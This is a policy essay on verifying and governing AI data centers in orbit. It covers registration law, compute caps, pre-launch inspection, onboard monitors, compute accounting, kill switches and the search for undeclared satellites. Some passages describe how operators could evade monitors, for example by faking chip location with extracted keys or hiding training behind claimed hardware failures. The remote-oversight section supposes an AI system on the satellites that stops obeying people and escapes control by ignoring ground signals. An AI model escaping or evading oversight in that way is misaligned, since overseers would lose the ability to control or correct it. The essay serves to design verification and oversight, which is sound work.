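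The committee's version of the EU Space Act keeps the duty to register and adds an electronic certificate, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. It would also treat some applications as approved if the authority missed its deadline, according to WH Partners' *One Small Step For The EU Space Act* (2026). That would help companies plan, but an understaffed regulator could end up authorizing a satellite that nobody had examined.

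The military exemption may be the most important issue for an agreement on computing. The Commission's proposal excludes satellites used exclusively for defense or national security. Kubilius argues that satellites with mixed uses should meet the same technical rules as civilian ones, because they pose the same collision risks and could otherwise be used to evade the rules. An orbital data center that rents computing time to both armies and weather services would be one example. None of the competing versions is likely to make operators report accelerators, since the act is about safety, cybersecurity and environmental effects.

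### Frequency filings

Governments often first learn of a planned constellation from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). A government files on behalf of its operator, listing the planned orbits, number of satellites, radio bands and signal strengths. The ITU publishes the filing so that other governments can object to possible interference. The operator normally has seven years to put the frequencies into use, so a filing can appear years before any launch.

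Filings are cheap compared with satellites, and many describe systems that no one builds. Rwanda filed for about 327,000 satellites in 2021, and China filed for about 200,000 in December 2025, most of them in two constellations, CTC-1 and CTC-2. According to an article in the trade magazine POWER, the ITU can cancel the rights of these "paper satellites" if the operator misses its deadlines, but it sometimes grants relief. Rivada, a German company using frequencies filed by Liechtenstein, was due to launch a tenth of its constellation by September 2023, but the ITU postponed the deadline after the company submitted evidence of funding and launch plans.

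An ITU filing shows roughly how large a constellation a government wants the option to build, which the UN Register never does. It is weak evidence of computing, because a state does not have to report a satellite's power supply or its purpose beyond its radio service. ITU rules also do not cover lasers, so a state could command a computing satellite on frequencies already filed for a communications network and move the data by laser, without filing anything that suggested a data center.

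### Swarm's launch without a license

In 2017 the American startup Swarm Technologies asked the FCC to license four experimental satellites, each 10 centimeters square and less than three centimeters thick. The FCC refused that December because it doubted that American trackers could reliably follow objects so small. In January 2018 an Indian rocket put the satellites into orbit anyway.

The FCC learned of the launch afterwards and suspended its permission for Swarm's next launch. In December 2018 Swarm agreed to pay $900,000, accept closer oversight and notify the FCC before future launches. The FCC also warned launch companies to check that their customers had licenses. Tracking proved less of a problem than the agency had feared, and in 2019 it let Swarm launch 150 satellites of the same size.

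The case is evidence both for and against the effectiveness of supervision under Article VI. The United States found and punished the violation, and the company obeyed the rules from then on. But the punishment came only after the satellites were in orbit, and neither the Indian launch provider nor the American firm that arranged the ride had stopped the launch. For computing in orbit, a penalty after launch might come too late. The most practical remedy is for launch providers to require proof of a license before they load a satellite.

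Fines may also be too small to deter violations. POWER describes the FCC's first penalty for space debris, in 2023, when the satellite broadcaster DISH paid $150,000 for failing to dispose of a satellite properly. A company with a large computing constellation could treat such a sum as a routine expense.

### Sales in orbit and lenient states

If an American company sells a computing satellite in orbit to a Canadian one, Canada becomes responsible under Article VI for supervising the new operator. But Canada cannot register the satellite unless it is also a launching State, so the United States keeps jurisdiction over the satellite while Canada has authority over the company that operates it. Either government might assume that the other is checking on the satellite.

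The two governments can prevent this by agreeing who will do what. The buyer's state can take over the registration if it took part in the launch. When Hong Kong returned to China in July 1997, Britain removed several Hong Kong communications satellites from its registry and China added them to its own. Chinese rockets had launched them, so China was already a launching State.

National regulators can also learn of a satellite sale that the UN Register does not record. American export rules treat the transfer of certain satellites to a foreign owner as an export, even though the satellite stays in orbit, and the FCC must approve the transfer of a radio license. But an operator could rent all of a satellite's accelerators to a foreign customer without selling the satellite.

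Companies may also choose a lenient licensing state from the start. Communications companies have limited freedom to do this because they need access to customers. A satellite licensed abroad needs the FCC's permission to serve users in the United States, and the EU Space Act would impose a similar condition.

This pressure is weaker for a data center. A communications satellite must send its signal to the countries where its customers live, while a computing satellite can send its results to a ground station in any willing country, and from there by cable to the customer. Regulators in the customer's country might never deal with the satellite. They could still act against the customer, or a company that sells computing there, if they knew where the work had been done.

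### The "digital flag state"

Joseph Yaffe is the chief operating and legal officer of Aetherflux, an American startup developing solar power and computing in orbit. In Bloomberg Law's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* (2026), he imagines a New York bank that sends a fraud-detection model to a satellite, which then passes over a country under American sanctions. He argues the bank cannot be sure whether it has exported its data.

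He proposes that regulators interpret the State of registry's jurisdiction under Article VIII as covering data and software as well as hardware. Other countries' data laws would apply only at ground stations, where data leave for orbit and return. To qualify, an operator would have to use cryptographic attestation, in which the hardware produces signed evidence that nobody has tampered with it.

Part of the problem he describes may not exist. Under American export rules, launching an item into space is not an export, and no country has sovereignty over the orbits above it. The State of registry already has authority over the operator, so the main change would be to keep other countries' laws from applying in orbit.

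Other governments have little reason to agree that the licensing country's law should displace their own. An American reinterpretation of Article VIII would not release a company from European data law, which applies wherever the company processes data. The Disruptive Competition Project asks whether the EU would accept the licensing country's law when deciding if personal data may leave Europe. It also wants Congress to prevent flags of convenience, which would become more attractive if one state's law displaced all others.

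Vishal Sharma, an AI governance advocate, argues in JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) that users' home laws still apply but regulators cannot enforce them because they cannot board a server in orbit. He mistakenly ties Article VI to the launching State instead of the appropriate State. A court can order the company's staff to produce records and can fine the company, so he also exaggerates when he describes such servers as beyond the reach of any subpoena. But he is right that no outside regulator can check those records against the machine. He wants international law to require monitoring software built into the hardware.

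A narrower version of Yaffe's rule would suit an agreement on computing better. It would make the State of registry answerable for the software and data on board as well as the hardware, without stopping other governments from questioning companies on their own territory. It would also need a rule such as the "genuine link" that Ali proposes, or a company could choose the government least likely to question it.

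## Verifying orbital computers that have been declared

From a licensing file, a government learns what a company has said about its satellite, and other governments may learn nothing. Suppose states went further and agreed to declare every large computer, on the ground or in orbit, and to cap the size of AI training runs. A training run is the long calculation that produces an AI model, and researchers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A state that declared an orbital data center would then have to satisfy the others on three questions:

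- **Existence:** are the declared accelerators really aboard the declared satellites?
- **Capacity:** how much can they compute?
- **Use:** what are they computing, and are they training a model above the cap?

### Methods designed for the ground

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives an early list of ten methods. Governments could use five without the other state's consent: satellite images, whistleblowers, and data on energy use, customs and payments. Three are inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI companies. The other two rely on chips that report their location or raise an alert when someone uses them for a forbidden purpose.

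Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain in more detail how to check use. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race toward superhuman AI. Under what they call compute accounting, an operator logs every job its chips run. Verifiers re-run some of these jobs on a computer that both sides trust, then check that the chips' unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

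To verify that the declared chips exist, inspectors could count them and install cameras, which needs no new technology. A chip could also prove roughly where it is by answering signals from several servers, since the delay in each reply limits how far away the chip can be. MIRI's *Summary* of the paper, published in March 2026, warns that an attacker could extract a chip's secret key and use it to fake the chip's location.

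Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, propose a way to check jobs while keeping them secret. The operator's equipment would produce a cryptographic commitment for each job. This short code reveals nothing about the data but lets the operator prove later which data it used. The operator would then disclose selected jobs inside a neutral data center that both states had built and secured, and only the verdict would leave it. They think states could not verify rules on data center computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort.

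The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists audits, software records, hardware checks and whistleblowers as the main options. It reports wide disagreement about whether hardware checks could work between rival states. The most optimistic experts estimated that they would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought them impossible.

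Most of these plans depend on people entering buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, seven of which include on-site inspectors. Six include challenge inspections, which a state can demand when it suspects a violation. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about verification partly because inspectors can often make up for technology that is not ready.

Neither the UN brief nor Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison considers computers in space, and MIRI's *Summary* describes finding a chip's location "on Earth". Harack and colleagues come close by calling for research on data centers in containers, which an army could move to undisclosed places. Inspectors cannot visit a satellite either, although everyone can see where it is.

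### A declared cluster of 440 satellites

Suppose an American company operates a declared cluster of 440 satellites with 227 kilowatts each, the average implied by Starcloud's plans. The total of about 100 megawatts could run about 100,000 accelerators at one kilowatt each, the ratio Koopmanschap and Barten use for Nvidia's H100 on the ground. The United States has registered every satellite, and China wants to check the declaration.

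| Question | What existing law and practice offer | What China would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | entries in the UN Register, checked against tracking data | whether the accelerators are aboard |
| Capacity | photographs of solar arrays and radiators, and any figures in license filings | the number of accelerators, which could be anywhere from about 40,000 to 235,000 |
| Use | a report under Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty, if the United States considered one feasible | whether the report was true |

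No provision requires the United States to report computing capacity or lets China check how the computers are used. The right to visit under Article XII does not extend to orbit. The American government can demand the company's records, but China would have to rely on that government's account of what they contained.

The Register and tracking data can confirm that a declared satellite exists, but not that it carries the declared computers. An operator could launch satellites with empty racks and put the missing accelerators in a secret building on the ground. The satellites would still match both records, and the declaration would help hide an illegal data center.

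How hard it is to check the use of a declared computer depends on the cap on training compute. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with strict caps, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The lowest cap comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a MIRI draft for a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft would also require monitoring of training runs from 10²² FLOP upward.

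An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training. The table assumes that a training run achieves a third of that speed and that linked satellites spend no time waiting for one another.

| Cap on a training run | Time for the whole cluster | Time for one satellite | Share of the cluster's yearly capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 8 hours | 5 months | 0.1% |
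| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.5 days | 4 years | 1% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 11 months | about 420 years | 95% |

Under the highest cap, China would only need good evidence that the cluster had spent about three weeks of the year on something else. Under the lowest cap, a single satellite could exceed the limit in five months without exchanging data with any other. Newer accelerators do more work per kilowatt, so they would reach either cap sooner.

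### Inspection before launch

Inspectors could answer most questions about the computers' existence and capacity by looking inside the satellites before launch. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes a precedent from the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and checked every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

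A satellite factory would suit this kind of inspection because everything a satellite will ever contain passes through it. Inspectors could count the accelerators, record their serial numbers, measure the power supply and list every radio and laser terminal. They could then seal each satellite and watch workers load it into the rocket. Other states would track the satellite into orbit, so the company could not easily swap it for an empty one.

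The inspectors could open a random sample of the satellites instead of all of them. If the company had altered 22 of the 440, inspectors who opened 55 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Those 22 satellites would carry about 5,000 accelerators, which Scher and Thiergart give as an example of a modest group that could join others in a large training run. If the company had altered only one satellite, inspectors would need to open 418 for the same chance of finding it. If 22 were altered in a constellation of 100,000, they would need to open about 12,700 for the same chance of finding one.

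The work of verification would therefore grow with the size of the constellation, unless states accepted that a few thousand accelerators might go undetected. They could accept that risk much more easily under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP than under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Harack and colleagues write that nobody can verify the entire structure of an advanced chip after it has left the factory, except perhaps by methods that destroy it. Inspectors could take a few chips apart, but what they found would apply to the others only if the chips were identical.

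Governments would have reasons to refuse inspection, since inspectors might learn trade secrets or see military equipment on mixed-use satellites. Even a thorough inspection would not settle how the computers are used. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon.

### Sealed monitors and slow links

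After launch, other states would need equipment on the satellite that kept reporting and that the operator could not alter. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor beside each accelerator that could save snapshots of the accelerator's memory and control which other chips it exchanges data with. An enclosure could destroy the chip if someone tried to open it. They thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. The UN brief suggests simpler devices, such as power meters and bandwidth monitors that detect tampering, but these cannot show what a chip is calculating.

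Inspectors could also record a hash, a short code computed from the satellite's software, and later compare it with the hash the satellite reports. *AI Verification*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, lists this as one way to show that a system still complies after an inspection. The comparison is useful only if the operator cannot make the satellite report the old hash while running new software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes hardware-based methods in general as feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice".

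A limit on data links might be easier to enforce. Scher and Thiergart consider this approach especially promising and give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to the outside. Such a group could answer users' questions but could not efficiently join other groups in training a model. A satellite with 227 accelerators already resembles one of these groups, and inspectors could count its laser terminals before launch.

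Training a model across several satellites would take far more communication than running one on a single satellite. If each accelerator produced 1,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second at four bytes each, a link of about 7 megabits a second could carry the satellite's whole output. Satellites training a model together would have to exchange updates to its parameters, the numbers it learns. With a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one exchange would be two terabytes. That would take about 26 days over the 7-megabit link, but 16 seconds over a link of one terabit a second, the low end of what Google hopes to achieve between closely spaced satellites.

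Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study by a research group that works on the effects of advanced AI, puts today's commercial laser links at 1 to 100 gigabits a second. It concludes that orbital data centers will probably be limited to running trained models at first. That would make an early agreement easier to verify, because an operator not planning to train in orbit would lose little by accepting slow links. But Google's planned 81-satellite cluster depends on fast links, so its operator would object.

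A limit on links may also become less effective over time. If engineers compressed the updates a thousandfold, the 26 days would shrink to about 38 minutes, which an operator might accept if the satellites exchanged updates only occasionally. The limit would not stop a satellite from training a smaller model alone.

### Records from the chips

To check directly how a computer is used, states would need records of individual jobs. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft by Cankaya, proposes network taps, which copy the traffic between machines. The operator keeps the copies, and the verifier receives only cryptographic commitments to them. The verifier later picks a few commitments at random, and the operator must produce the matching data for a secure evaluation.

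The taps could go aboard before launch, and the commitments are small enough for the satellite to send by radio. An article on War on the Rocks, a website about military affairs, proposes that a jointly governed secretariat receive tamper-evident records of chip use. The secretariat could compare the satellites' records with those from data centers on the ground to look for a training run split between the two.

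Signal delays could show that the reporting chips were in orbit. When a satellite 500 kilometers up passed over a Chinese ground station, a direct reply would take at least 3.3 milliseconds. If the satellite secretly relayed the question to a building in America 10,000 kilometers away, the reply would take at least 67 milliseconds longer. But if the company had extracted the chips' keys, one small processor on board could reply on behalf of hundreds of missing accelerators. The test could therefore support an inspection before launch but not replace it.

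Compute accounting would be difficult for a cluster this large. Its 100,000 accelerators would provide 876 million accelerator-hours a year. On the assumptions in the table of caps, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 8.3 million, so the company would have to account for more than 99 percent of its hours to rule out such a run.

Broken hardware would make this harder, because a dead accelerator sends no records, just like a working one whose operator has bypassed the monitor. Forethought assumes that an orbital data center loses about 9 percent of its computing power a year, because nobody can replace failed chips. If accelerators failed steadily through the first year, about 39 million accelerator-hours would be missing from the records, more than four times what the forbidden run would need.

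Radiation would cause smaller discrepancies. Forethought estimates 0.01 to 0.1 uncorrectable memory errors per accelerator per year, or roughly 3 to 27 a day across the cluster. Cankaya warns that a mismatched record does not by itself reveal whether the cause was a cheating operator, a software fault or a cosmic ray. The agreement would collapse if inspectors treated every fault as a violation, but they would deter nobody by accepting every excuse.

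He recommends that the parties measure normal error rates in advance and agree on steps for investigating anything unusual. On the ground, investigators could remove the machine and examine it as a last step, but in orbit they would have only the data the satellite sent them.

States could reduce the need for investigation by agreeing on strict rules in advance. They could count a silent accelerator as working unless a sealed switch had cut its power, and require the company to shut down a satellite with too many unexplained hours. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a similar rule for hardware on the ground, where operators must power off anything inspectors cannot verify and prove that it stays off. Strict rules would be expensive for an honest company with unreliable satellites, but they would remove much of the advantage of pretending that hardware had failed.

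### Checks at ground stations

An orbital data center needs links to facilities on the ground, which inspectors can visit. They could install network taps at declared ground stations, compare the volume of traffic with the declared jobs, and inspect the company's control center. Staff there could also report violations.

These checks would catch some lies about ordinary services. For example, a company that claimed to process weather images for customers would have to explain why its satellites received almost no images. The checks would work less well at detecting training. An operator could upload the data slowly over months, among other traffic, and then train for weeks with little contact. Sending down a finished model of two terabytes would take less than three minutes at 100 gigabits a second.

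To protect models from theft, Forethought suggests launching satellites without a model, then training one in orbit or uploading it over an encrypted link, and never sending it back to Earth. A company could adopt this design for good security reasons, but inspectors on the ground would then never see the finished model.

Operators could also bypass the declared stations by sending data to a communications satellite by laser or to a station in a country outside the agreement. Inspectors could guard against this by recording every terminal on the computing satellite before launch. The agreement could also require onboard monitors to report each connection the computing satellite made.

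### Whether being in orbit helps

Orbit has one advantage for verification because it makes computers hard to reach. Cankaya's design requires cameras, sensors or guards to monitor continuously who enters a data center and which devices they touch. Only another spacecraft could reach a satellite, and trackers would probably notice it approaching. Forethought argues that orbit almost eliminates insiders and physical access as threats to a company's models, especially if the satellites have no docking ports or outside data connections. The same isolation would make it very hard for the company itself to add accelerators or rewire a monitor after inspectors had sealed the satellite.

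This argument does not fit every design. Starcloud's long-term plan is a station with a central spine where modules of about 40 megawatts each would dock. A station of 100 megawatts would need three modules, and the company could add more later. Inspectors would have to check each new module before launch, and other states would have to watch for uninspected modules arriving at the station.

Software is a bigger problem, because operators can change it from the ground. An article in the National Law Review claims that operators cannot easily update, patch or override orbital AI systems after launch, and concludes that governments must set limits beforehand. The conclusion is sensible, but the claim holds better for hardware than for software.

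The main objection is that inspectors cannot return to a satellite once it is in orbit. Cankaya treats physical security and random inspections as prerequisites, not as extra assurance, and doubts that any seal will fully withstand a highly capable state in the near future. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for an AI treaty, in which monitoring networks collect most of the evidence and inspectors visit when something looks wrong. For a satellite, the visit would have to be a close-approach inspection, which shows only the outside.

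The monitors will also fail, and nobody can repair them in orbit. If one breaks while the accelerators beside it keep working, other states lose their evidence. Engineers could install spare monitors, or wire each one so that its accelerators lose power when it stops. States could also keep a few of the inspected satellites on the ground and run the same jobs on them to learn which faults are normal. These measures would not help with a hidden radio or a chip weakness that inspectors missed before launch. Either would remain for the satellite's whole life.

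It is therefore easier to trust an earlier count of the hardware when the computers are in orbit, but harder to resolve doubts about how they are used. Being in orbit would help most with verifying a limit on how many accelerators a state may put in space, and least with verifying a ban on particular kinds of training.

An agreement would also come too late for satellites already in orbit, because nobody could add monitors to them. Forethought assumes that an orbital data center lasts about five years. If governments agreed on monitors in 2032, satellites launched without them could remain in use until about 2037, unless the parties switched them off.

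### Remote oversight

On the ground, an operator can shut down a whole facility by cutting its power. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this as the last resort when other checks fail. But each of the 440 satellites would have its own power supply, and no police officer or inspector could reach the satellites.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in a 2026 essay that governments must solve this problem before companies launch much computing power. He accepts that American law would still apply to American satellites. But if a company ignored the government, or an AI system on the satellites stopped obeying people, officials would have to choose between hoping the company obeyed a court order and shooting down the satellites. He thinks that without better options, they could respond too weakly to a serious danger or destroy valuable satellites over a minor one.

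He wants every orbital data center to have reliable remote oversight and a kill switch under government control. As the most cautious option, he suggests a dead man's switch, which would shut the satellites down if they lost contact with the ground. That would prevent an AI system from escaping control by ignoring signals from the ground, but a fault or jamming could also shut down an honest operator's satellites.

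Leicht worries just as much about who would control such a system. Today states, counties and foreign governments can influence AI companies because the companies' data centers and markets are spread across many places. Moving the computers to orbit would concentrate that influence in a few federal agencies, such as the FAA and FCC, and the authorities around a few launch sites. An official who could see what the satellites were doing and turn them off would have great power over the companies and everyone who depended on them. Leicht wants governments to decide who will run the system before they need it, and not to hand it to "an unconstrained executive".

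The danger would grow if several states shared the switch. China might insist on being able to stop American satellites that broke the agreement, but it could also stop them during a trade dispute or a war. The switch would also give hackers a single valuable target. Forethought notes that the 2022 attack on the satellite company Viasat disabled thousands of modems across Europe through one weakness on the ground.

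States could give the joint secretariat the records but leave the power to shut down a computer with the State of registry, as its jurisdiction and control under Article VIII already suggest. American law could also require a court or a second agency to approve a shutdown, except in an emergency. China would then learn of a suspicious training run but would depend on the United States to end it. If the cluster could exceed the cap in eight hours, the warning might come after the run had finished.

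## Finding orbital computers that have not been declared

Checks on a declared cluster start from a list of satellites that the operator's government supplies. They would do little to limit computing if that government could put an equal number of undeclared satellites in orbit. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden computers is the part of verification most likely to fail as the limit on computing gets lower, and that a regime that cannot find them monitors only what states choose to show. They were writing about buildings on the ground. Satellites are easier to find than buildings, but other governments have far fewer ways to learn what is inside them.

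Computing in orbit can be public and still undeclared. Starcloud advertises the accelerator on Starcloud-1, but if the United States has reported the satellite to the United Nations only under the letter C, the accelerator is undeclared. No agreement specifically requires states to report computing, so nearly all computing in orbit is undeclared, and very little of it is unlawful.

### What a state can leave out

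| What the state has not declared | Existing duty | Evidence that could expose it | What would stay unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| the satellite itself | parties to the Registration Convention must register it | tracking data compared with the UN Register | whether the omission was deliberate, and what the satellite does |
| its purpose, under a vague general function | none, if the description is true | solar arrays, radiators, license filings | whether the power runs computers |
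| a computer on a satellite with another main purpose | no separate registration | contracts, advertising, more power than the main purpose needs | whether the computer only serves that purpose |
| a change of use after launch | none, only a recommendation to report it | new customers, new data traffic, docked modules | whether the use has changed at all |
| an object beyond Earth orbit | the same duty to register | the launch, telescopes, radio signals | where the object is now and whether it still works |
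| a facility built from lunar material | disputed | deliveries from Earth, images from lunar orbit | whether it is a space object, and which state controls it |

A state that never registers a satellite breaks the Registration Convention, but it can claim to be late because the Convention sets no fixed deadline. Registering the satellite with a vague description carries less legal risk than not registering it. For example, the United States could correctly register a computing satellite under code C, but describing it as a weather satellite would arguably break the duty to report its general function.

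### Computers carried on other satellites

A hosted payload is a device built into a satellite that belongs to someone else. Morozova and Vasyanin, in *Glances at Currently Debated Issues Related to the Registration of Secondary Payloads*, conclude that such a device counts as a component part of the satellite because it cannot carry out its mission alone. The State of registry therefore has no duty to register it separately.

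States have used this freedom since 1976, when three American satellites for commercial shipping also carried radio equipment for the US Navy. In 2009 the communications satellite Intelsat 14 carried an internet router for the Defense Department, which is close to a hosted computer. The United States registered all four satellites and never mentioned the extra equipment. Japan was more open, and told the United Nations that two of its satellites launched in 2014 carried hosted payloads.

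A registered satellite can also carry equipment for another state that the registration does not mention. Intelsat 22, launched in 2012, carried a radio payload for Australia's armed forces. The United States registered the satellite without mentioning the payload. As State of registry, it kept jurisdiction over the payload, although Australia was using it. Morozova and Vasyanin recommend that a State of registry report any foreign payload, its operator and the state responsible for it. An agreement on computing that covered only satellites built mainly as data centers would leave out a foreign army's computer on a communications satellite.

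Some computers already fly aboard spacecraft that serve other purposes. *Glass Box at Orbit* (2026) describes a Hewlett Packard Enterprise computer, installed on the International Space Station in 2021, that ran protein-folding models and wildfire-detection software. The company D-Orbit sells cloud computing on its ION spacecraft. Both are public, so a search is enough to find them.

If an operator did not publicize an orbital computer, the best outside evidence of it would be that the satellite had much more power and radiator area than its stated work needed. That evidence is weak for small computers. An imaging satellite may carry an accelerator to sort its own pictures, and its operator may rent out the accelerator's spare time. States would therefore have to agree on how many accelerators a satellite can carry before it must be declared, whatever its main purpose.

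### Changes after launch

If an operator changes an accelerator's work by sending new software, the satellite may look the same from outside. Evidence of the change would have to come from people and records on the ground, such as customers, employees, contracts and the company's own logs.

New hardware is easier to notice. The lawyers Morozova and Vasyanin describe two plans from the 2010s for adding equipment to satellites in orbit. The operator SES designed its SES-16 satellite with a port where a later payload could dock, and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA worked on small modules that robots would attach to satellites. They think the SES payload would need its own registration because it would fly separately before docking. They doubt that a DARPA module would count as a separate object because it is closer to a spare part, although it would also be launched separately.

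Trackers could see such a delivery even if no state registered it. *GCAT*, McDowell's (2025) public catalog of artificial objects, records each time an object undocks, attaches to another, re-enters or moves to a different body. A catalog like this would show that a module had joined a computing satellite, but not what the module contained.

### Beyond Earth orbit

States have sometimes failed to register distant objects, despite their duty to do so. *Unregistered Satellites* lists ten that the United States, Japan and the European Space Agency did not register, probably by accident.

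Other states would see the rocket leave and could estimate its maximum payload, but tracking the object afterwards is harder. A radar echo from the Moon's distance, about 384,000 kilometers, is more than a billion times weaker than one from 2,000 kilometers, so trackers have to rely on telescopes, the spacecraft's radio signals and the operator's announcements. The standard American catalog mainly lists objects near the Earth, and *GCAT* (2026) has separate lists for the parts of a mission farther out.

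An unregistered computer in lunar orbit would be easy to detect at launch but could be hard to track over the following years. If trackers lost it, they could not tell whether it had failed, moved or landed. A landing would change its legal position, because other states could then ask to visit it under Article XII.

### Buildings made from lunar material

Suppose a company lands a machine that fuses lunar soil into walls and a roof, then fills the building with accelerators from Earth. The machine and the accelerators are space objects or parts of them because they were launched, but that reasoning does not cover the walls, which were made on the Moon.

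Mineiro and Lal (2014), in *Legal Uncertainties Related to Additive Manufacturing in Space*, knew of no state that had registered an object made in space, and point out that the registration rules were written for launched objects. They find a partial answer in the United States' registration of satellites released from the International Space Station, which suggests that a station can be a "facility" from which an object is launched. By the same reasoning, a satellite assembled at a station and then released could count as launched, but a building that stays on the ground could not.

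Other lawyers see less of a gap. Muzyka (2023), in *Space Products and Space-Made Products*, writes that objects manufactured in space have legal recognition similar to that of ordinary space objects. Article VIII, as quoted in The Space Review, gives this view some support because its sentence on ownership mentions "objects landed or constructed on a celestial body". But the same sentence describes these as objects "launched into outer space", so it may refer only to structures assembled from parts that came from Earth. Hobe (2007), in *Spacecraft, Satellites and Space Objects*, notes that in practice "space object" means something launched or intended for launch.

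The uncertainty affects control as well as registration. Hobe thinks that jurisdiction over an unregistered object would depend on who owns it, as the Moon Agreement provides. Mineiro and Lal ask whether, when something a machine made is sold, the machine's launching State stays liable for it or the buyer's state takes over. If an American company sold the lunar building to a Japanese one, each government could argue that the other was responsible for it.

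The gap matters less for verification than it might seem. The company's government must still supervise its work on the Moon, and the Article XII right to visit a station applies whether or not anyone launched it. For the foreseeable future, the accelerators would have to come from Earth, so other states could estimate the maximum number at a site from the landers that supplied it. That estimate would no longer be reliable if factories on the Moon ever made chips.

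There is no reliable notice that the building exists. The main space powers have only one binding treaty duty to give such notice, the qualified one in Article XI. *The Registration of Lunar Activities* (Sundahl and Salmeri, 2021) argues for updating the registration system because states designed it for objects in Earth orbit, not for activities on celestial bodies.

### Comparing a catalog with the Register

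McDowell's comparison of tracking data with the UN Register is the best public method for finding satellites that states have not registered.

1. **Start with a catalog.** The US government has numbered the objects it tracks since the late 1950s, beginning with the rocket stage from the first Sputnik.
2. **Keep the payloads.** Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, counts 16,946 payloads among 44,964 cataloged objects, so this step removes about 28,000 rocket stages and pieces of debris. McDowell flags doubtful cases separately from clear ones.
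3. **Prepare the Register.** McDowell made his own edition of states' filings. He corrected errors and kept what the states had reported apart from what he had learned elsewhere.
4. **Match the two lists.** The international designator usually identifies the same object in both.
5. **Search other states' filings.** A satellite missing from the American filings may appear in the British or Japanese ones.
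6. **Allow for delay.** In a review that used filings published up to early 2015, McDowell listed the satellites launched in 2014 separately, because he did not yet consider them overdue.
7. **Find the responsible state.** For each satellite left over, he names the government that he thinks should have registered it and suggests why it did not.

The result is a list of satellites to ask about, and being on it does not establish a violation, since McDowell thought few of the omissions he found were deliberate.

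Comparing a catalog with the Register cannot reveal what an object does, because neither list records function in a useful form. A catalog gives an object's orbit and origin, while the Register may describe its function with a single letter. Suppose a state operates three satellites with identical computers. It leaves the first unregistered, and it registers the second under "practical applications" and the third as a communications satellite, both accurately. The comparison finds only the first, because the other two match their Register entries.

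Even when the method finds a satellite, observers can misjudge its purpose. Around the time of the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, the United States discovered several unannounced Soviet objects in low orbit. Americans feared they might be nuclear weapons, but the objects were planetary probes that had failed to leave Earth orbit.

### A screening example

To find computers on registered satellites, governments would need a test of what each satellite does. They might combine photographs, infrared measurements and orbital data to flag satellites that look like data centers. No such test exists with known error rates.

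Suppose that 10 of 14,000 active satellites carry hidden computers, and that a test catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the other satellites. The 14,000 is rounded from the "more than fourteen thousand" in an abstract by Muhammad Rabeet Ali, reproduced on Legal Theory Blog.

- True alarms: 90 percent of 10 is 9.
- False alarms: 1 percent of the other 13,990 is about 140.
- Chance that an alarm is right: 9 out of 149, or about 6 percent.

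A government that accused the owner of every flagged satellite would be wrong about 15 times for each time it was right. Hidden computers are so rare that even a good test would produce mostly false alarms. The same test is good at clearing satellites, since it would pass about 13,850 that have no hidden computer and only one that does.

Now suppose there are a million satellites. The answer depends on whether the number of hidden computers grows too.

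| Active satellites | Hidden computers | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 | 10 | 9 | about 140 | 6% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 1,000,000 | 714 (the same share) | about 643 | about 9,990 | 6% |

If a follow-up test had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, it would cut the 149 alarms among 14,000 satellites to about eight true ones and one or two false. Among a million satellites with 10 hidden computers, about 100 false alarms would remain. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent if both tests rely on a satellite's appearance, because a radar satellite with large arrays and radiators could look like a data center every time.

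Huber has studied a similar problem, how to find a nuclear warhead hidden on a satellite. He imagines inspector satellites that approach Starlink satellites and fire a narrow beam of high-energy photons at them. The photons would split some atoms in a warhead's uranium or plutonium, and a detector would count the neutrons that came back. In his simulation, 69 inspectors could check all 7,852 Starlink satellites on station within five years, with a 90 percent chance of detecting a single warhead. He sets the false alarm rate at 0.1 percent, or about eight satellites. An inspector would then return to each suspect at closer range and look for gamma rays that linger after the beam stops.

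His method would be hard to apply to computers. A warhead contains material that no communications satellite needs, but an accelerator chip is made of much the same silicon and copper as other electronics. Inspectors also could not use a beam to determine what the chip was calculating.

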